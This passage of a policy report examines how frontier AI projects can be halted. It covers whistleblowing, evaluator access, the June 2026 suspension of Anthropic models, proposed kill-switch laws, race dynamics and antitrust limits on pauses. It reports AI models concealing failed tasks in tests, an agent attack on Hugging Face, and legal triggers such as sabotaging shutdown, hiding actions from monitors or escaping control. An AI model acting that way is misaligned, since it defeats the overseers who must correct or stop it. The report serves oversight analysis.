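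The law might not help the invented company's head of safety. Four concealed failures in 300 sessions are a reason to worry, but she might struggle to show that they posed a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper, and it might not protect a contractor who ran the tests. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees and prevent companies from having people sign away its protections.

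Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches of it anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board gets a summary every quarter. The company also shares unredacted risk reports with its regular staff, so thousands of people can notice if the public version misleads. It promises that non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, will not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause exists.

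Events at OpenAI in 2024 showed why such promises matter. Under the company's exit papers, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreement.

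Ordinary shares can also keep people quiet, because an Anthropic employee whose warning frightened investors would lose money herself. An assessor should read the exit agreements and ask whether anyone can delay or cancel a former employee's right to sell shares.

### Staying or leaving

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also took that danger seriously but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning,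 published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Safety staff have a good case for leaving. Their presence makes a company's products easier to sell and its promises easier to believe, even when executives ignore their advice. Those who leave can speak to the public and help regulators or evaluators, who need people with their experience. Leaving also ends the slow pressure, described earlier, to see the project as its defenders do.

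An employee who leaves the company stops seeing new evidence. She can describe the models she saw, but the next decision about whether to stop will depend on tests she never sees. Her old team also becomes less likely to object, particularly if the company replaces her with someone who worries less. Whether she should leave therefore depends on her job. Someone who can halt a training run, or who would be the first to see a concealed failure, does more good by staying than someone whose reports go unread.

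Worried employees could also resign together, or promise to. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision to fire the CEO by threatening to leave, and most of them never had to go. A public pledge to resign if the company breaks its stopping rule would give it more reason to follow the rule, and the signatories would still be there to notice a violation. The pledge would work only if enough signatories were hard to replace.

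The company can also remove people. By October 9, OpenAI had fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. The timing alone doesn't show why OpenAI fired them, but evaluators who rely on one insider can lose their best source in a day.

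### A checklist for adequate access

Much of the following list comes from the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and the auditing proposal. The questions on removal and consequences are especially relevant to whether a project would stop.

1. **Timing:** Do evaluators see models during training and internal use, early enough to affect the next decision?
2. **Reach:** Can they use the same systems, logs and messages as senior staff who assess the same risks, and talk to any employee in private?
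3. **Method:** Do they choose their own tests and follow up on surprises?
4. **Money:** Are they free of shares in the company, other business with it, and fees that depend on the result?
5. **Removal:** Is their funding safe after a bad report, and must the company explain publicly if it ends their access early?
6. **Publication:** Are redactions limited to stated reasons and a fixed period, and may evaluators reveal what the company refused to show them?
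7. **Route:** Do complete findings go directly to people who can order a halt, without passing through executives first?
8. **Consequences:** Has the company said in advance which findings will stop work, and does work wait for the report?

Transluce's pilot does well on money and on the route, because OpenAI's safety committee will receive the complete findings and Transluce may reveal which requests for access OpenAI turned down. The pilot does poorly on reach, and Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee's power to order a halt is also least certain while a model is used only internally.

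## Giving a government or court the power to order a stop

A developer can carry on after an evaluator reports a danger, but a government can make it stop. The largest case so far is the US Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and led the company to withdraw them for everyone.

### The June order from start to finish

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter asking it to suspend Fable 5. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Within hours, customers could no longer use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

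Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the workaround was to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company warned that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

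The evidence had come from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. They had got Fable 5 to identify several security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested on the same task could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and weaker model. If so, the withdrawal did very little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government hasn't published its own evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew something more.

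On June 26, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote that negotiations had brought "significant progress", and the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

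The order worked fast because Anthropic had little choice. People can go to prison for wilfully breaching US export controls, so R, the penalty for breaking the rule, was very high for the executives personally. The company stopped in an evening even though it thought the order was wrong, and neither its trustees nor METR could have forced it to stop that quickly.

In other ways the order is a poor model. It dealt with who could use two finished products and did not restrict training. As far as the public knows, it set no conditions for resuming, so Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government. A government that hasn't stated its conditions can keep adding to them. Some of what the company promised, such as computing power for research, has little to do with the Amazon technique. However, Anthropic doesn't say the government demanded these things, and some of the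 work was already under way.

Officials didn't explain the legal basis either. An earlier legal memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, describes how broadly export rules can apply. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and in some circumstances the Commerce Department can notify a company in writing that a particular action needs a licence. However, the rules generally don't cover software that anyone may download, so they would be of little use against a developer that had published its model's weights.

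### What officials and judges can order today

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release about 12 days later.

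The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this is in effect licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration finished the details of its framework in early August and declined to publish them. A developer may therefore need permission to release a model, and the public would not know what test the model had to pass. A further agreement that AI executives signed with the president in September recommends controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system.

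California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, but Perez points out that neither law lets the officials who receive a report halt the model. To stop it, they would have to persuade the company or find another law to use. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger.

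The European Union has a stronger power on paper. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, a 3 percent fine equals about 55 days of European sales, which might not be enough to make it withdraw a model permanently. The power also concerns the European market, so it offers no clear way to halt a training run in California or a model that only the developer's staff use.

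Courts have broad power to order people to stop what they are doing, but someone has to sue first and bring evidence. To win an order before trial in a US federal court, the claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, as the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). This test is poorly suited to rare disasters. In the earlier example, stopping was in everyone's interest at any risk above 1 percent, but a judge who took "likely" to mean more than 50 percent would let the developer continue at a risk of 10 or even 40 percent. A legislature could set a lower threshold for this kind of danger.

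On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times). OpenAI's own halts had already ended by then, so the suit is more likely to affect later projects. It makes future accidents look more expensive to every developer. Judges can also supervise a company's conduct for years, as they have with Microsoft in an antitrust case.

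### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would create a direct power to order a stop. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them, none of which was law as of December 4. The fourth in the table, the AI Kill Switch Act, was with a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in October.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What they could halt | On what evidence |
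|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 23, since revised) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff's proposal) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Any advanced model's release, until it has approval | Evaluations before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities above a set pace | Evaluations, including by government staff inside the companies |
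| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced July 23) | The secretary of homeland security | A system in operation, or access to it | A defined incident that has already happened |

The MONITOR Act would most change what happens when the evidence is unclear. A developer would need approval before releasing a model, so uncertainty would hold up the release. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of the development process, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier Senate draft would have overridden them in return for a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

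The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) spells out its emergency power in detail. The secretary could act after any of these incidents:

- A model sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from the software monitoring it.
- It does something nobody intended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It escapes control, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

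Before ordering a stop, the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and inspectors would verify its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

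Under the bill, a developer that disobeyed an order to stop could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day between July and September, so it could pay the maximum fine with about 11 percent of its revenue. The bill would also let the attorney general seek a court order, which an executive would find harder to treat as a business expense.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. This exemption is reasonable, since developers might otherwise avoid tests that could get them shut down, but it means the secretary could do nothing about the invented company's model, which concealed failed tasks only in test sessions. The exemption might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and lawyers could argue over whether the exemption ended when the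 agents reached the internet.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied what has stopped harmful AI systems. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately apply rules he had set beforehand to classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. He then dropped the incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80 percent.

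In the other 241 cases, the stop usually came from people in institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff | 32 |

Perez also identified 632 cases in which a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. Of these, 506 lacked someone with the legal authority to order or carry out a stop, and the other 126 lacked the technology. Legal authority was the missing element in 92 percent of the cases involving economic harm, 90 percent for societal harm and 83 percent for informational harm such as deepfakes, but only 20 percent for physical harm. It was also the missing element in 14 percent of the cases involving systems that acted largely on their own.

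That last figure is limited evidence that engineers, more than legislators, need to solve the problem of stopping AI agents, because it rests on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, most involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The figure is less relevant to a frontier developer with a tested halt command than to a carmaker whose cameras fail to see a truck.

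Perez describes other weaknesses in the study. The two language models agreed about 80 percent of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed, he changed five. He also decided in advance to treat harms from AI-generated content spread on platforms as legal gaps, which raises the share of cases attributed to legal gaps. The database mostly records things that went wrong. If an engineer halts a system before it hurts anyone, the incident probably never gets recorded, so dangerous systems may be stopped more often than the study suggests.

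The remaining 340 cases are the most relevant to whether people are willing to stop. In each, someone could have stopped the system with a switch or a legal power, but nobody did. The data don't show whether those people were unaware of the harm, disagreed about it or had something to lose. Giving more officials the same power might not have helped.

### The gaps in the law, and Perez's remedy

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven, including the EU AI Act and laws in China, South Korea and Vietnam. South Korea's law is unusually direct, letting the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The count slightly understates how common such requirements are, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which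 few people would expect to include a shutdown power. Without those, the proportion is seven out of 27. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume.

To fill these gaps, Perez proposes several legal duties and powers:

- **Capacity:** Every company that controls a point where someone could halt an agent must maintain the means to do so, and use it when ordered.
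- **Emergency orders:** A supervising agency can order cloud companies, model hosts and similar firms to cut off a specified activity when serious harm is imminent.
- **Limits on orders:** Each order gives reasons, expires after a short period unless the agency shows that it is still needed, and states what must be true before service resumes and who certifies it. The companies affected get a prompt review.
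- **Evidence:** Businesses that use a high-risk system report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time. Credible evidence from them obliges the regulator to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators have a legal right of access.
- **Fallbacks:** Hospitals, banks and utilities must be able to provide a minimum service while the AI is off.

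The fallbacks would make the other powers easier to use, because withdrawing a model does less harm if a hospital can treat patients without it. The limits would have improved the June order, which gave no public reasons and had no published expiry date or conditions for resuming. Aviation regulators already set conditions for resuming. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and in November 2020 it let each aircraft return to service only after a specified list of corrections had been made.

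Perez's emergency power is for serious and imminent harm, so it would rarely apply to a training run whose danger might appear a year later. He also discusses chips that would stop working unless someone regularly renewed their authorisation. A regulator who was unsure about such a run could then stop it by declining to renew. How well this worked would depend on who held the power to renew and what they knew.

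### Misuse, ignorance, mistakes and delay

A president could use a stopping power to punish a company or to help its rival. Anthropic has concrete reason to worry about this. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February, and that the administration was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The think tank accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, but complains that outsiders can't tell. It wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and the possibility of a congressional override.

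Those protections would help, but full disclosure isn't always wise, because publishing a working way around a model's safeguards would aid attackers. The government could instead show the details to a judge in private within a few days and publish a summary. If the government alleged in the summary that a model had an unusual ability, other developers could check whether their own models had it, as Anthropic did in June.

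Officials may also know too little to judge a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring models to pass government tests before release constrains developers only to the extent that the testing agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the staff and tools to keep up. The problem looks manageable, since there are only about five frontier developers, and the institute suggests that the government might test models faster and more independently than private assessors could. Officials also need less expertise if the developer has to prove that a model is safe, because finding a flaw in the developer's argument is easier than finding the danger unaided.

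Some stops will be mistakes, and they can do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

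This is a strong argument for short, specific orders, but a weaker one against having the power at all. Suppose a 30-day halt causes everyone a loss of 1, on the scale where a disaster causes a loss of 2,970, and gives testers enough time to find and remove any real danger. If officials are wrong 99 times out of 100, a hundred halts cause a loss of 100 and prevent a loss of 2,970. It would be absurd to accept that error rate for small dangers, and the danger behind the June order may have been very small.

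Requiring approval before release can also delay useful models for no benefit. A deadline helps, but lawmakers then have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If it counts as refusal, the agency's backlog will hold up developers' releases. One compromise is to let the agency extend the deadline once, for a fixed time, if it publishes its reasons.

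### When the government wants the project too

All of this assumes that officials would stop a dangerous project if they could, but a government may want the project as much as the developer does. President Trump has promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", and the Defense Department buys AI services for classified work from OpenAI. Halting a frontier model might deprive the armed forces of something they were relying on.

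The break-even formula shows how far this could move a government's judgement. If a government counts only its own citizens, and they receive half of the world's gain of 30 and suffer a tenth of the loss of 2,970, its break-even risk is 15/312, or about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for everyone. If it also values a military lead over other countries at 60, the figure rises to 75/372, or about 20 percent, the same as the developer's. The military lead doesn't belong in everyone's total, because one country's lead is largely a loss to others. An honest, well-informed regulator who reports to that government could therefore still let the project continue at a risk of 10 percent.

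Having separate agencies promote and regulate a technology would help. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new commission. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. An independent agency whose heads served fixed terms would be safer.

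Courts can rule against a government, but they tend to defer to it on military questions. *Winter*, the case that set the test for orders before trial, was about Navy sonar exercises that environmental groups said were harming whales. The Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the exercises, largely because it gave great weight to the Navy's need to train. Suing for damages after the harm is done can also fail. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada while assuring people downwind that they were safe. A federal judge awarded damages to some of the victims in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the award because the law shielded the government from liability for such policy decisions.

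Legislatures are better placed to stop a project because they control public funding. In 1971, Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner that President Nixon wanted, even though the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Britain, France and the Soviet Union were flying their own prototypes. Congress could stop a military AI programme in the same way if it knew the programme existed. It has much less financial control over a developer that can raise money from investors, so to stop a private project it would have to pass a law, and probably get the president's signature.

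Other countries can act when the home government won't. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and European regulators followed the next day. The FAA, which regulates Boeing at home, acted on March 13, the last of the main regulators. The delay was short, and the FAA may have wanted more evidence, but passengers in much of the world didn't have to wait for its decision. The European Commission could similarly withdraw an American AI model from sale in Europe while the US government was still defending it.

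A secret military model would never go on sale, and the EU AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military use. Other governments would have to rely on diplomacy and international courts. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. While the case continued, the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory. France ignored the order and tested for two more summers. It then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and moved its tests underground.

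## Keeping a stop in place when rivals continue

If the head of safety at the invented company halts her training run, the rival will still launch next month. The rival may take her company's customers and some of its researchers, and its model may hide failures too. If the rival is less careful than she is, halting the run could make the world more dangerous.

A pause can raise the overall risk of disaster even if it makes the pausing developer's own project safer. In a hypothetical case, the first developer to finish decides what happens to everyone. A careful developer's project has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a careless rival's has a 15 percent chance, and the careful developer is 70 percent likely to finish first. The overall risk is 8 percent. A six-month pause would let the careful developer cut its own risk to 2 percent, but would reduce its chance of finishing first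 to 50 percent. The overall risk would then rise to 8.5 percent.

Anthropic made this argument in February when it dropped its general commitment to halt. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### Two games

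Whether rivals can escape this problem depends on what each would gain by continuing while the other paused. The table shows what one developer gets, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If a developer gets 4 by continuing alone, it does better to continue whether or not its rival pauses. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both developers therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't solve it, because each developer gains 1 by breaking its promise, but a penalty greater than 1 would make keeping the promise the better choice.

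If continuing alone is worth only 2, a developer would rather pause as long as its rival does. Let q be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 3q and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is better when q is more than 50 percent. In this assurance game, the developers have to trust each other to pause, but they don't need a threat of punishment.

A pause is harder to keep in place when it depends on more rivals. If it is worthwhile only when all four rivals join, and each is independently 80 percent likely to, the chance that they all do is 41 percent, and a developer would continue its project. For that chance to reach 50 percent, each rival would have to be about 84 percent likely to join.

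Developers can also respond to what their rivals did last month. Suppose a developer that continues alone gets 4 a month, and a joint pause collapses as soon as somebody discovers the cheating. Compared with keeping the pause, the cheating developer gains 1 for each month it goes undetected and loses 2 for each month after that. If discovery takes a month, the losses soon outweigh the gain. If it takes a year, the developer may have built a lead that nobody can close.

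### Which game the developers are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as the "classic prisoner's dilemma". Many executives and researchers say they want everyone to slow down together, but that doesn't settle whether the description is right. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would rather all slow down than all continue, and so would players in a game where each prefers to slow down if the others do.

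A better clue is what a developer says it would do if the others stopped. In June, Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). That is how a player in the assurance game would behave. But Anthropic risked little by saying this, because nobody could yet verify a pause.

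OpenAI's August pause was a weak test of whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic carried on, as it would in one, but said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI had also stopped only some of its work, and only briefly, so this was not the joint pause that Anthropic had described.

The incentive to continue also depends on how long a lead would last. Continuing alone might well be worth 4 or more if AI that automates research would let the leader pull ahead permanently, but much less if rivals can copy each advance within months. Axios notes that openly downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap, which makes a lead less valuable but also means more developers would have to join a pause.

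Fear of disaster also lowers the expected payoff from continuing alone. If the payoff of 4 ignores the possibility of a disaster that would leave the developer with 0, a 25 percent chance of disaster reduces it to 3, the same as the payoff from joining a pause. If the chance is higher than 25 percent, the developer would rather join a pause than continue alone.

Developers may therefore face different games at different times. A company gains little by carrying on through a rival's two-week pause, so short joint pauses may need only assurance that rivals will pause too. A year-long pause just before AI could automate research would be much more tempting to break.

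### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how far competing teams would cut back on safety. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a precaution of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

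A team gets 1 if it wins safely. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own precautions. When every team's skill is public, the best team's level of precaution equals its lead over the second-best team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, precaution is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving enmity raises precaution to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

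The next table applies their model to teams with full enmity whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger because the leader then has a closer competitor. But if teams know only their own skill and barely mind losing, an extra team can reduce the danger, since the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two.

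Knowledge increases the danger here because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much caution to give up to get ahead. A team that doesn't know where it stands may already be winning, so cutting corners could ruin its own success. But knowing more about rivals can also reduce the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and skill between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own skill and 42 percent when they know everyone's.

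The model assumes a single winner and a single choice, and no team can propose a pause or punish cheating, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a real disaster is. Its results do suggest that an inspector checking a joint pause should tell rivals whether a developer has stopped, but not how much progress it had made.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Developers can respond to the race argument by making their promises conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic's two duties to delay, for example, apply only if it clearly leads or if every relevant rival has strong safeguards. The company has also promised a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. That promise does not necessarily require it to delay any work.

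OpenAI's own clause allows it to relax its requirements only after it confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Each company judges for itself whether its condition holds. Anthropic admitted in the February version that it would often lack the information to tell and would have to use its "best judgment". Since rivals keep most of their work secret, somebody with a stake in the answer can usually find a respectable reason for either one:

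| Condition | A judge who wants to continue | A judge who wants to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | "Rivals may have better models that they haven't announced." | "No rival has shown anything comparable." |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | "One of them hasn't published enough for us to be sure." | "They have all published safety arguments." |
| A rival has released a high-risk system without safeguards like OpenAI's | "Its model looks dangerous, so we can relax ours." | "Nobody has proved that its model is dangerous." |

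The judge can reach any of these answers without lying, by deciding how much evidence is enough after seeing which answer would be convenient. Anthropic's wording makes continuing easier, because its duties to delay depend on "clear evidence" of a lead and "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor. When the evidence is poor, neither duty applies.

Clauses like OpenAI's could also let the least careful developer set the standard for the others. For example, two careful developers could both relax their standards to slightly above those of a third. Anthropic warned about this outcome, but it could happen without any developer pausing.

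An outside evaluator could judge these conditions better. METR has already examined internal models at four developers, so one body can compare several companies without showing any of them the others' work. A developer could agree to wait 30 days for the evaluator's answer, and to treat the condition for a delay as met if the evaluator couldn't tell whether it was. A director can already compare what the company tells investors about its lead with what it tells its safety reviewers.

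### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research done by AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. According to Perez, 1,293 people had signed by mid-September. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

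The lab employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios reported that OpenAI helped with the wording. The company's endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the need to slow down "at some point in the future". The request was useful because companies can't keep a joint pause without such tools, but making it required little sacrifice.

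Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks that today's models could teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
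2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's CEO used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, and he said explicitly that it would not halt training. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed him the same day. The head of Google DeepMind also backed him that day.

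The first step is under way at Anthropic and OpenAI. The second has so far led to a plan for a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the three companies are modelling it on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

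李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that under the plan the body would also support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. None of these functions would let it make a member stop. The companies also don't expect Meta and many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, so a careful member would still have rivals outside the body's rules.

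The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an order, according to 李. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, even though the employees had asked for the government's help because the companies couldn't easily coordinate.

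Amodei's third step has barely begun. After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks.

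Neither government has announced a limit on training. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that hears promptly about the other's accident may find a similar fault in its own country's models.

### Whether rivals may agree to stop

Companies that agree to pause together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn deals to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause could look like such a deal, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products.

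Courts may not accept safety as a defense under antitrust law. Felstead points to a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

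The risk depends on how the pause works. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety conditions. Felstead compares several versions:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk but may achieve little.
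- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failure still restricts another's output.
- The developers sign an agreement with each other. This carries the highest risk, because the promises, inspections and penalties that would make the pause work are also evidence of an illegal deal.
- A law requires developers to stop at a set threshold. The antitrust problem then largely disappears, because the companies are obeying the law instead of making a deal.

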